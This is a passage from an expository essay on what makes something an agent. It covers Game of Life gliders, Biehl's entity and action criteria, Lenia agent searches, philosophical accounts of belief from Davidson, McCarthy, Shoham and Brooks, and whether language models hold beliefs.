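. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0, the cell at the top and the cell at the left end of the row of three have only one live neighbour each, so they die. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours, so they come alive. The other three live cells survive. At every later step, two cells again die and two come alive. After two cycles, none of the original five cells is alive.

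When a glider crosses the grid, every cell stays where it is and only its state changes, so no material moves. A bacterium also replaces its parts, but each molecule travels with the bacterium until it is replaced. If a glider is one thing that persists, its identity must lie entirely in how the cells' states produce one another.

### What a glider can survive

In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, Beer (2004) proposed the glider as a simple model of autopoiesis, or self-production. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced this term for a network of processes that produces its own components. They considered it the defining organisation of living things.

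Ten years later, Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, worked out everything that can happen to a glider in one step. To do this, he had to decide which cells belong to the glider. People usually identify it with its five live cells, but these change correctly only if the cells next to them are dead, and whether those cells stay dead depends on the live ones. Beer therefore counts the 17 dead neighbours, which form a boundary around the live cells, as part of the glider. A ring of 24 further cells is the glider's immediate environment.

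Each of the 24 cells can be live or dead, which gives $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Apart from rotations and reflections, a glider has two shapes, which Beer calls the wedge (steps 0 and 2 in the diagram) and the rocket (steps 1 and 3). He placed each shape in every possible surrounding, with the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether a glider was still there one step later. The wedge survived 72,440 of the surroundings and the rocket 22,496, so for each shape, more than 99.5% of the surroundings destroyed the glider.

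Maturana and Varela called the set of interactions that a system can survive its "cognitive domain". Beer acknowledges that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. The surroundings that a glider can survive fall into six classes, according to the state in which they leave the glider. Two classes have no effect, and the others change its shape, orientation or direction of travel. Because surroundings in the same class leave the glider in the same state, it cannot distinguish between them. Beer argues that these classes are the only distinctions available to a glider, although they do not match categories like "food" or "predator".

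The effect of a disturbance also depends on the glider's state. Some surroundings that only reorient a glider in the wedge state destroy one in the rocket state. Beer concludes that a glider's state and its surroundings jointly determine what it does next. This does not establish the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require, since the surroundings depend just as much on the glider and the same rule governs both.

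When Beer let the surroundings develop by the rule, the wedge survived a second step in only 4,458 of the 72,440 surroundings where it had survived the first, and it survived more than ten steps in 2,241. When two gliders meet on an otherwise empty grid, either at least one is destroyed or both continue as if alone. Neither can deflect the other, because deflecting a glider takes live cells in at least two separate places around it.

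Later papers study gliders as a biologist might study a species. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) derives all the possible "lives" of a glider in very small grids. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer starts from random grids and explains how the density of gliders changes over time as they form, persist and are destroyed.

To count deaths, one must know when a glider has died. Game of Life enthusiasts have ways of changing a glider's direction, but in every case Beer had examined by 2014, the method destroys the glider and creates another several steps later. He treats the result as a new individual. Biehl points out that Beer's approach leaves such decisions open. One could say that a glider ceases to exist whenever its organisation is interrupted, even if it recovers. One could also say that it survives as long as it has the potential to recover, but then a series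 of disturbances might take the pattern very far from anything like a glider. Or one could count any self-sustaining organisation as a continuation, in which case a blinker (a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical) could turn into a glider and remain the same individual.

### Entities whose parts predict one another

Biehl wanted a criterion that would find candidate agents in any such system without anyone knowing beforehand what to look for. His working definition of an agent is an entity within a larger system that perceives, acts and pursues goals. He requires a definition of entities to allow for three properties of gliders: they extend over several cells and time steps, they move from one set of cells to another, and they can be present in one history of the grid but absent or elsewhere in another.

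Many formal models of agents fail this requirement. They represent the agent by a variable, such as the contents of a robot's memory, which exists in every possible history and changes only in value. Other methods search the grid for interesting structures at each time step and then have to match them up between steps. The matching usually works for a lone glider but becomes ambiguous when two collide. Biehl instead evaluates whole patterns in space and time, where a pattern is any selection of cells at any selection of steps, together with their states at those steps.

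The idea is that every part of an entity should make the rest of it more probable. Biehl compares this to organisms, since one finds far more whole animals than isolated parts of animals. For a pattern $x$ and a way $\pi$ of dividing it into parts $x_b$, he calculates

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the whole pattern, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the parts were independent. The result is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. Biehl repeats the calculation for every way of dividing the pattern into parts and keeps the lowest value, which he calls complete local integration. The pattern is an entity if this value is above zero.

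One of his test systems has two cells, here $A$ and $B$, that never change and never influence each other. Suppose each starts live with probability 1/2. The table gives the criterion's result for three patterns over two steps.

| Pattern | Probability of the whole | Weakest division | Product of the parts | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ is live at both steps | 1/2 | Between the steps | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1 bit |
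| $A$ and $B$ are live at the first step | 1/4 | Between the cells | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ are live at both steps | 1/4 | Between the cells | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0 |

Only $A$'s own history is an entity. The last pattern shows why Biehl takes the lowest value. Dividing the pattern between the two steps gives 2 bits, because the cells' states at one step completely determine their states at the next, but dividing it between the cells gives zero, because it consists of two unrelated things.

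The criterion sensibly excludes combinations of unrelated things, but it admits some odd entities, such as a cell that never changes. If the system runs for a third step, "$A$ is live at the first and third steps" also scores 1 bit, although it leaves out the second step. Biehl reports counterintuitive entities in his examples too. He does not need every entity to be a plausible agent, since the requirements of perception, action and goals are supposed to exclude the implausible ones.

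Biehl calculated his entities only for two systems with two cells and three time steps, and the criterion is also very hard to apply to anything larger. The live cells of a glider over one cycle make a pattern of 20 cell states, and there are more than 50 trillion ways to divide that pattern into parts.

### Acting when the rule decides everything

In a cellular automaton, the rule determines everything that happens, which conflicts with the usual idea that an agent makes its own actions happen. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) observe that people tend to call an event an action when its causes are hidden or poorly understood, and that nobody calls a sunrise an action. They therefore define an action as an event that could not have been predicted from the entity's surroundings.

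More exactly, an entity acts at a given step if there could have been a different entity that

- occupied the same cells at that step,
- had exactly the same surroundings, and
- was different at the next step.

The surroundings are identical in the two cases, so an observer within them cannot know which entity is there and therefore what will happen next. An observer who noticed the difference earlier must have forgotten it, because a memory of it would make the surroundings differ. Biehl says that a glider can act in this sense, because another glider could fill the same patch of an empty grid and be about to move in another direction.

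Unfortunately, the cell that never changes can also act by this definition. $A$ could have been dead instead of live with $B$ the same, and it would then have been different at the next step. $A$ therefore acts whenever it stays live. Biehl acknowledges that one of the actions in his small examples casts doubt on the motivation for the definition. Random events would also count as actions, and Biehl and Polani rely on the definition of entities, or on a future account of goals, to exclude them.

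Biehl and Polani's definition of perception follows Beer's more closely. They take all the entities that share a past up to some step, and count possible surroundings as the same perception if they give the same probabilities for what the entity will be next. Beer groups a glider's surroundings in the same way, but without probabilities, because the Game of Life is deterministic.

Perceptions are unique only if two different entities with the same past never occur together. Biehl's entities violate this condition. For instance, "$A$ is live for two steps" and "$A$ is live for three steps" are both entities, and both occur in any history where $A$ is live for the first three steps. So he has to choose which entities to include, and different choices can lead to different perceptions.

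Biehl leaves goals undefined. He regards identifying entities as preparation for defining goals, since one can only look for a purpose in a series of actions after establishing that they belong to the same entity. He mentions inverse reinforcement learning as one possible way to define goals. His later work with Virgo starts from beliefs and goals instead of patterns. Others have continued to look for measures of agency on the grid. The preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) proposes information measures of self-determination and tries them out in the Game of Life.

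### Searching for agents in Lenia

Gliders are too fragile to be convincing agents, so some researchers have looked for sturdier patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life that Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced. A cell in Lenia can have any value from 0 to 1. At each step, the program takes a weighted sum $x$ of the values around a cell and converts it into growth or decay with a function such as

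$$G(x) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

This equals 1 when $x = \mu$ and falls towards −1 as $x$ moves away from $\mu$. A cell therefore grows if its neighbourhood is neither too empty nor too crowded, which is a smooth equivalent of having three live neighbours.

In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues looked for versions of this rule in which a moving pattern could survive collisions. They combined ten growth functions, which gave them 130 adjustable numbers, and also adjusted the starting pattern. A separate layer of the grid held obstacles, which destroy any matter that enters them. A pattern can detect an obstacle only by touching it and losing its shape.

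The search repeats four steps.

1. The program chooses a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached so far.
2. It retrieves the settings that came closest to that position in earlier attempts, and in most rounds changes them at random.
3. It runs the simulation for 50 steps with randomly placed obstacles and measures how much the final state differs from a disc of matter at the target. It then adjusts the rule and the starting pattern to reduce the difference, and repeats this 15 or 125 times.
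4. It tests the new settings with 20 other arrangements of obstacles and stores the average position the pattern reached.

Targets start close by and gradually move into the area with obstacles, so the program finds patterns that hold together and move before it has to find ones that withstand damage. Hamon and colleagues ran the whole search ten times and compared it with random settings, using about as many simulations for each.

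| | Search | Random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Settings to evaluate | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Moving agents | 486 | 30 |
| Moving agents that survived over 95% of obstacle tests | 261 | 20 |

Every pattern went through 50 obstacle tests. Each test lasted 2,000 steps, 40 times as long as the simulations in the search, and had 24 obstacles, one of them directly in the pattern's path.

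The search was much better than random sampling at finding moving agents, but the agents it found were not more likely to be robust. Just over half of them passed the obstacle test, compared with two-thirds of the random ones. However, the search's ten best agents moved through obstacles more than three times as fast as the ten best random ones. Results also varied widely between the ten runs of the search. Two runs produced 183 of the 261 robust agents, and one produced none.

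Hamon and colleagues then tested the patterns in conditions that the search had not included. When the obstacles moved one cell per step, the ten best patterns from the search survived 97% of the time, and at three cells per step they survived 32% of the time. The ten best patterns found by hand in earlier work on Lenia survived 2% of the time at the lower speed and never at the higher one. However, the hand-found patterns withstood heavy noise better, surviving 70% of the time when noise affected every update, compared with 32% for the patterns from the search.

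Some of the patterns could also share a grid with others of their kind without merging, although they all consisted of the same sort of cells and followed the same rule. Hamon and colleagues suspect that this is a by-product of the search, which penalised patterns that grew too large. Some collisions between two patterns produced a third.

In these results, a pattern counts as an agent if it remains a single coherent thing for 2,000 steps without vanishing or spreading too far. Even a motionless blob can qualify. A "sensorimotor agent" must also move and survive more than 95% of the obstacle tests. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies and leave applying more formal definitions to future work. They relate their measure of robustness to Beer's account of the glider, since both concern which disturbances a pattern can survive. Lenia has far too many possible disturbances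 to list, so they could test only a sample.

Kenton and colleagues' test, however, would probably not classify a Lenia pattern as an agent. If obstacles started to repair patterns instead of damaging them, the pattern could not learn to seek them out. The search could find new settings that produce patterns that do, so the search, rather than the pattern, adapts to the consequences of the pattern's behavior.

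### Whether a pattern has a body

A glider meets the minimal definition of embodiment, but so would almost any cluster of live cells. Definitions that require a material body exclude all these patterns.

Hamon and colleagues have a better reason for regarding the patterns as embodied. Unlike a robot, a moving pattern in Lenia has to keep rebuilding its body, growing at the front while dying away at the back. The body also determines the pattern's direction. When they removed part of a pattern, the damage itself made it turn, with no controller to detect the loss and choose a new course. In this respect, the pattern is more like a bacterium than a Khepera robot is.

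The pattern needs no supply of matter or energy to make this body, though. Ordinary Lenia lets matter appear and disappear freely, and neither Lenia nor the Game of Life has anything corresponding to energy. Baltieri and colleagues warn that studies that abstract from the physical substrate in this way may leave out important properties. Biehl omits energy on purpose, to find out whether agents are possible without it, and says he would welcome finding that they are not.

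Some more recent automata add physical limits. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Lenia that conserves mass, so a pattern can grow only by taking matter from somewhere else. According to Hamon and colleagues, it also lets several species share a grid and compete for matter. This makes it harder for a pattern to persist, but conserving mass does not force the pattern to do work, which Kauffman and Ruiz-Mirazo require of an agent. In *Information-driven evolution in energy-constrained cellular automata* (2026), processing information does use energy. However, the programmer puts a small adaptive agent in every cell, so the paper does not address how an agent could arise from cells that are not agents.

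### Whether a pattern can fail by its own norm

Biehl describes a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring to give an agent something to lose by picking a "heart" pattern and judging the agent by how long it protects the heart from destruction. Biehl objects that the dynamics of the system, rather than an outside choice, should determine which patterns matter. If preserving a chosen pattern were the only aim, the best rule would be one under which no cell ever changed.

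Conway's rule refers only to numbers of neighbours. Which surroundings destroy a glider depends on how the glider holds together, and Beer and colleagues show how to derive this viability constraint systematically from the glider's own organisation. This partly answers the worry that the stakes in a simulation are really the programmer's, because the programmer decides how cells change but does not separately decide what is good or bad for a glider.

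Beer calls the surroundings that a glider survives "good" for it and the fatal ones "bad". Ezequiel Di Paolo has argued that self-production alone gives a system only this all-or-nothing norm. He thinks one situation can be better or worse than another for an organism only if it can also regulate itself in relation to the limits of its viability. Beer replies that the disturbances a glider survives leave it in different states, which affect what it can survive next. For example, a glider in the wedge state can survive more than three times as many surroundings as one in the rocket state.

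Beer's reply shows that some states are safer than others, but Di Paolo requires the glider to do something to reach them. An undisturbed glider alternates between wedge and rocket regardless of what lies ahead. By Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, it is therefore at best an individual with a very simple norm.

The Lenia patterns come closer to meeting the definition. When one hits an obstacle, it regrows and often turns, which changes what it will run into next and helps it stay intact. Hamon and colleagues used a score to search for these patterns, but nothing calculates that score once the search is over. The pattern then lasts or disintegrates because of its own dynamics, so it doesn't seem to serve only the score. Natural selection shaped bacteria in a somewhat similar way without making their norms external.

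It is less clear that the researchers' tests measure failure by the pattern's own norm. A pattern that shrinks to nothing has certainly failed to maintain itself. A pattern that keeps growing fails when its total mass reaches 6,400, enough to fill about 10% of the grid. Hamon and colleagues chose this limit to detect patterns that explode, but it does not show when, or whether, such a pattern's organisation breaks down.

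## Beliefs as a required part of an agent

We can apply the earlier definitions to a glider or a Lenia pattern without asking what it believes. Many philosophers think those definitions therefore leave out what makes a movement an action, which is that someone did it for a reason.

### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson gave the standard version of this view in 1963. On his account, a person's reason for an action consists of a desire, or some other attitude in favour of an outcome, and a belief that the action will help to bring that outcome about. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) give the example of Janine, who took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain. She presumably also wanted to stay dry. Davidson argued that the reason must also cause the action. If Janine had this belief and desire but took the umbrella only because she had promised to return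 it to a friend, they would justify taking it but would not explain why she did.

This helps distinguish diving off a cliff from absent-mindedly walking off it, a case that Barandiaran and colleagues left open. The diver wants to reach the water and believes that jumping will get her there, while the walker has no such belief. Davidson later found that being caused by a belief and a desire is not quite enough to make a movement intentional. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that letting go would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify exactly how a reason has to cause an action.

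In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies a similar account to machines. He defines an intentional agent as something that can act "in a goal-directed manner, based on intentional states such as beliefs and desires". For free will, he also requires that the agent have alternatives and that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does, conditions that a sleepwalker normally doesn't meet.

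If agents need beliefs, whether a dog or a robot counts as an agent depends on what a belief is. Davidson's account of belief excludes dogs, while the computer scientist John McCarthy's includes thermostats.

### Davidson's argument from language and error

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs. He started from the fact that beliefs are very specific. As Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate, someone can believe that Cronos is the father of Zeus without believing that Cronos is the father of Jupiter, although Zeus and Jupiter are the same god.

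Such distinctions are hard to find in an animal. Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat towards an oak and barks up at the branches, although the cat has swerved and climbed a maple. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. We could ask a person whether they thought the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, but nothing the dog does seems to settle whether it thinks so. Davidson also thought that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and have leaves. He did not claim that this proved dogs have no beliefs. His main argument has four steps.

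1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of a belief.
2. To have the concept of a belief, it must understand that a belief can be mistaken, so it must grasp the difference between what someone thinks is the case and what is the case.
3. A creature can grasp this difference only by communicating in a language. Speakers who respond to the same objects and interpret each other's words sometimes have to conclude that one of them is wrong.
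4. So only a creature with a language can have beliefs.

Davidson supported the first step with an example about surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find none. To be surprised rather than just startled, I have to notice that my belief was false, which is a thought about my own belief.

Davidson concluded that dogs and very young infants lack beliefs. If agents need beliefs, then dogs and very young infants are not agents, and neither are the bacterium, the Khepera robot or the thermostat.

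The first step is open to doubt. A creature can have a cold without having the concept of a cold, and it is not obvious why belief should be different. Surprise may show only that humans can think about their beliefs, not that every believer must do so. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe learning as detecting a mismatch between an expectation and an outcome, then revising the expectation. A dog that finds its bowl empty and starts searching elsewhere might learn in this way without thinking about its expectation. As for the third step, Davidson admitted he did not know how to show that communication was the only way to acquire the idea of error, though he could not think of another.

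Pacherie (2026) argues more broadly in *Agency* that taking human intentional action as the model makes it difficult to say what simpler forms of agency are. Davidson's argument implies that a dog's search for food is not intentional action, but it doesn't explain how the search differs from the rolling of a stone, which a biologist would also want to know.

### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, attributes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". It believes the room is OK when the temperature is within a degree of the setting, and its goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather or even about whether the heat is on. It also doesn't understand the concept of "too cold", because those words belong to our language and not to the thermostat.

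McCarthy does not define belief by what goes on inside a particular kind of machine. He imagines a function $B(s,p)$ that is true when the machine, in state $s$, believes the sentence $p$, and he gives criteria for judging whether a proposed $B$ is a good one. Among them are these:

- The beliefs include some of the obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- New beliefs come from observation, from communication or from earlier beliefs, and do not change too quickly.
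- The beliefs are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- No smaller set of beliefs would account equally well for what the machine does.

The last criterion excludes stones, since we can explain why a stone does nothing without attributing beliefs to it. The thermostat passes because its beliefs are consistent and come from observation, and it acts on them in accordance with its goal.

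McCarthy's thermostat can also be wrong. If someone holds a candle under it, then on his account it believes that a cold room is too hot. Davidson would deny that this is a belief because the thermostat does not understand that it could be mistaken. McCarthy requires only that the state fit into a reasonable pattern of observation and action. He would even say that a thermostat still knows the room is cold after somebody has cut its wires to the furnace, because describing it this way could help someone repair it.

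An obvious objection is that the word "belief" is unnecessary here, since anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict its behavior without it. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, makes the same point about a light switch. We could describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is coherent, but it "does not buy us anything" because we already have a simpler, mechanical explanation.

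McCarthy largely concedes this for the thermostat. He says he chose it partly as a provocation, and that ascribing beliefs to it helps only modestly. One benefit is that a description of thermostats' beliefs applies to more of them than any description of their parts, because they measure temperature by different mechanisms. His better examples are more complicated systems, such as a computer shared by many users. When it refuses to run someone's program, the reason may be that it "believes" the user has exhausted his quota or the program needs something unavailable. A repairer can test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the system works inside.

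McCarthy also describes a case in which complete knowledge of the physics would not be enough for prediction. Conway's Game of Life can contain self-copying patterns that are general-purpose computers. McCarthy imagines a population of these "Life robots", each of which knows the rule of its world and the starting state of the grid. A robot could simulate the history of its world, but the simulation would run more slowly than the world, so it would never catch up with the present. A general shortcut is also impossible, because a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others by attributing beliefs and purposes to them.

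These examples show that the concept of belief can be useful, but that it is awkward as a condition of agency. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it in terms of beliefs. If a machine had beliefs only while they helped us explain it, it could stop being an agent once we learned how it worked. McCarthy avoids this problem by distinguishing whether attributing a belief is legitimate from whether it is useful, so attributing beliefs to a thermostat remains legitimate even when it is useless. But then the thermostat meets the belief condition, which excludes little besides things like stones.

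### Programs built out of beliefs

Shoham turned this way of describing machines into a way of designing them. He defines an agent as anything whose state somebody views as made up of "mental components" such as beliefs, commitments, choices and capabilities. He accepts that this puts agency "in the mind of the programmer", since something is an agent exactly when somebody has chosen to analyse and control it in these terms.

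But he does not let programmers attach the labels arbitrarily. To call part of a machine a belief, they must have a precise theory of belief that roughly matches the ordinary meaning, show that the part obeys the theory, and show that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing the machine. The light switch fails the last requirement.

In Shoham's notation, $B_a^t\varphi$ means that agent $a$ believes at time $t$ that $\varphi$ is true, and $\text{OBL}_{a,b}^t\varphi$ means that $a$ is committed to agent $b$ to make $\varphi$ true. A decision is a commitment to oneself. He requires that an agent's beliefs be consistent with one another, and its commitments too, and that the agent know which commitments it has. It also has to commit itself in good faith:

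$$\text{OBL}_{a,b}^t\varphi \rightarrow B_a^t(\text{ABLE}_a\varphi \wedge \varphi)$$

An agent that commits to doing something must believe that it can do it and that it will. Beliefs last until the agent learns something that contradicts them. At regular intervals, the program reads its messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out any commitment that is due.

Shoham imagines a welding robot called Calvin that has promised to weld ten cars for a worker named Alfred. At 12:15, when Calvin still has six of them to weld, another worker asks it to commit to four special orders that day. Calvin refuses because this would conflict with its promise. The second worker asks Alfred to release Calvin. When he declines, she appeals to the program that runs the plant, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars first.

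Calvin has a body, but Shoham's other example is an airline's booking program, which he includes partly to show that an agent need not be a robot. His definition therefore requires beliefs but not a body, unlike the definitions from robotics, which required sensing and acting but not beliefs. It also omits desires. Commitments, in Shoham's sense, are what an agent is bound to do, not what it wants, so his agents would not meet Davidson's account of acting for a reason. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe agents that come closer to meeting it, with beliefs, desires and intentions that represent their information, motivation and decisions.

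Wooldridge and Jennings tried to bring order to these usages by separating a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by people or others, and has some control over its actions and its internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language.
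- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes.
- **Pro-activeness:** it does more than respond, because it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

An agent in the stronger sense has all four properties, and people also conceive of it or build it using concepts usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

Wooldridge and Jennings do not discuss the test systems used here, but their definitions can be applied to them. A bacterium fails even the weak notion because it is not a computer system. A thermostat and a solitary Khepera robot fail it because they lack social ability. A language model that runs other software and works towards a user's goal plausibly meets the weak notion, and it also meets the stronger one if people find it natural to think of it in terms of beliefs.

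That last step is easy because of the word "either". Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, reads the strong notion as requiring the program to represent beliefs and other mental states explicitly, so one would have to look inside it to check. Wooldridge and Jennings's wording is looser, because it is enough that people think of the program as having beliefs. Lind considers both notions too strict.

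### Robots without a map

Shoham noted that a "counter-ideology" in AI denied that agents need high-level representations, and cited Rodney Brooks as a proponent. Brooks objected to robots that build a detailed model of their surroundings, then plan, then move. He preferred to connect sensing directly to movement, so that the robot relies on what it currently senses instead of a stored description of the world.

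His layered robot Herbert looked for drink cans in offices and picked them up. The part that found a can steered the body until the arm was lined up, but it sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers. No part of Herbert contained anything like the sentence "There is a can in front of me and I have stopped beside it".

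Randall Beer made a similar point with simulated creatures. In a 2003 study, he evolved one that moved from side to side beneath falling objects and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It centred itself under an object, scanned back and forth across it, and then either stayed or moved away. Beer analysed the whole interaction between its small neural network, its body and the object, and explained how it told the shapes apart without identifying any part of the network as a representation of a circle.

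If such machines are agents, agents don't need beliefs. A defender of belief can answer that a representation need not be a sentence. McCarthy never assumed that a machine stores sentences. The sentences in his function $B(s,p)$ are in whatever language is convenient for us, so he readily ascribes beliefs to dogs and corporations.

Shoham describes a more exact version, which computer scientists developed for networks of processors. A processor knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the network in which that processor is in its current state. By this definition, Herbert's hand could know that something was between its fingers, provided that nothing else ever interrupted the beam. It could know this without a sentence that states it, because the definition requires only a state that never occurs unless the fact is true.

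The problem is that knowledge of this kind can never be false, because the actual state of the world is always one of the possible states. If a loose wire could produce the same signal, the hand would not know that something was there, rather than believing it mistakenly. Similarly, the pond probe does not know from its count that the pond is rich, because a poor pond can also produce a run of lucky readings. Assigning probabilities to the possible states handles these cases, but that is a different account of belief.

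This sense of knowledge is also very permissive. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but few people would say the tree knows how old it is. Brooks or Beer could accept that their machines have such states and ask what calling them representations adds.

Requiring beliefs does sometimes add something to a definition of agency. A robot that returns to a charger it can no longer see needs some internal state that depends on where the charger is. Chai and Railton mention a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering around it, and the map will be wrong if somebody moves the furniture. Beer's creature and the robot Herbert don't show that such maps are never needed, but they do show that much adaptive behaviour is possible without them. A definition that requires maps will therefore exclude some systems that respond sensibly to their surroundings.

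### Agency as modelling

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, seek a definition that neither counts everything that interacts as an agent nor requires something like consciousness. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way "geared towards successive interaction". The system has to organise the data it receives, and the result has to influence what it does next, so a camera that only stores pictures would presumably not qualify.

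They distinguish three levels of modelling. At the lowest, a system only sorts its inputs into categories. At the next, its models influence one another through internal feedback. At the highest, it also draws on a record of its own past, giving some stored patterns more weight than others. Some systems at this level can also imagine future situations.

The lowest level requires very little. A thermostat sorts temperatures into too hot, too cold and acceptable, and this determines what it does next, so we can infer that it qualifies. Barzegar and colleagues say that a system of four electrons could have enough structure to model its environment, and add in a note that even a single electron might in principle. They also accept that whether something is an agent depends on how we describe it. An atom can be an agent if we treat it as a system of particles, but not if we treat it as a thing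 with no parts. This may suit their purpose, which is partly to understand observers in quantum mechanics, but it will not help a biologist decide what is special about bacteria.

Chai and Railton draw no line between agents and non-agents. They treat representation as one of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, along with having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting independently. A sponge larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle. They see little reason to deny it some claim to agency, as long as one remembers how limited it is.

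In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) want a threshold for agency, but they reject one based on belief because it would exclude most animals as well as machines. They attribute the belief threshold to Swanepoel (2021), who holds that agents act with intent and that intent requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.

In their own model, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its environment, how it can act, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions and goals in turn alter these factors.

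Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's definition requires neither belief nor consciousness, but it still excludes single-celled organisms. They say in a note that these organisms regulate themselves but do not act authentically in the required sense, because their response to something like light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are and not on what the individual has learned. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, regard the bacterium as a clear case of an agent.

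### Whether language models have beliefs

Large language models are a hard case for all these accounts because they use language fluently and can discuss the difference between what a person believes and what is true, which Davidson said animals cannot do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether these models have beliefs, partly because they disagreed about what would count as evidence.

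List argues that we should ask whether there are good reasons to explain what a system does by treating it as an intentional agent. A computer could meet this test even though it consists of mindless parts, since the same is true of a human body. List leaves open whether any current system qualifies, but he reports that Martela (2025) argues that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". On List's criteria, that would imply that they have beliefs, or something like them.

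Searle's argument leads to the opposite conclusion, and no amount of successful explanation would change it. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* argues that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that form alone is not sufficient for content because one formal system can have endlessly many interpretations. A better answer from a language model would still be output from a formal system. To change his conclusion, Searle would need to see a machine with the same causal powers as a brain.

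The argument is strongest against a program considered on its own. A model that receives images and sends commands is connected to the world much as Brooks's robots are, so an observer can no longer interpret its symbols in just any way. Searle would deny that such connections are enough, while McCarthy would think they supply most of what we rely on when we attribute beliefs to anything.

In the third step of Davidson's argument, speakers learn what error is by responding to the same objects as the people they interpret. This step counts against language models trained only on text. Their training data includes many descriptions of people being wrong, but they have never looked at a tree with someone and disagreed about what was in it. By Davidson's standard, a model that could see what its user was looking at and correct the user's mistakes would be a better candidate for having beliefs.

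In a version of their paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton say that the layers of these networks can contain patterns that work rather like categories, and that this lets the models simulate unfamiliar situations and answer "What if?" questions. They think this ability is still relatively shallow, and that it remains an open question how far it can take such systems towards real counterfactual reasoning. If the models became reliable at this, it would support the claim that they represent how the world works and have not just learned which words tend to occur together.

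Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil note that models sometimes give answers unrelated to the question, and take this as a sign that the models are not yet agents. They also mention that tiny changes to an input can make a machine-learning system's response completely wrong. These errors would also suggest that a model lacks stable beliefs, although the evidence comes from systems available by 2024. It is hard to say how much inconsistency would rule out belief. McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to attribute inconsistent beliefs to people as well as to machines.

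A language model's statements about its beliefs are weaker evidence that it has beliefs than a person's would be. DiFrisco says in Quanta Magazine that we can't test whether organisms devise their own goals unless they can report on their mental states. A language model can produce such a report on request. But it learned from text in which people often say what they believe, so it would probably produce similar sentences whether or not it had any beliefs.

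A more informative test would check whether one supposed belief affects many kinds of behaviour. Suppose that someone tells a model with software tools that a file has moved to a new folder. If the model believes this, it should look in the new folder, update any program that refers to the old one, and warn a colleague who is about to use the old address. If it then learns that the file never moved, all of these behaviours should change together. A model that did this consistently would meet most of McCarthy's criteria and give List a good reason to explain its behaviour by its beliefs. It would not satisfy Searle. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept that the model had beliefs and still deny that it was an agent, because looking in the wrong folder has no consequences for the model.

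## Beliefs attributed by an observer

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict it well by attributing beliefs to it. Consider a test of whether a language model acts consistently on what it has been told about a file. The test measures only the model's behaviour. Many philosophers would treat the result as indirect evidence of something inside the model, but Dennett thinks there is nothing further to discover.

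### Three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. One of these, the physical stance, uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. In principle it should work for everything, but it is often far too laborious.

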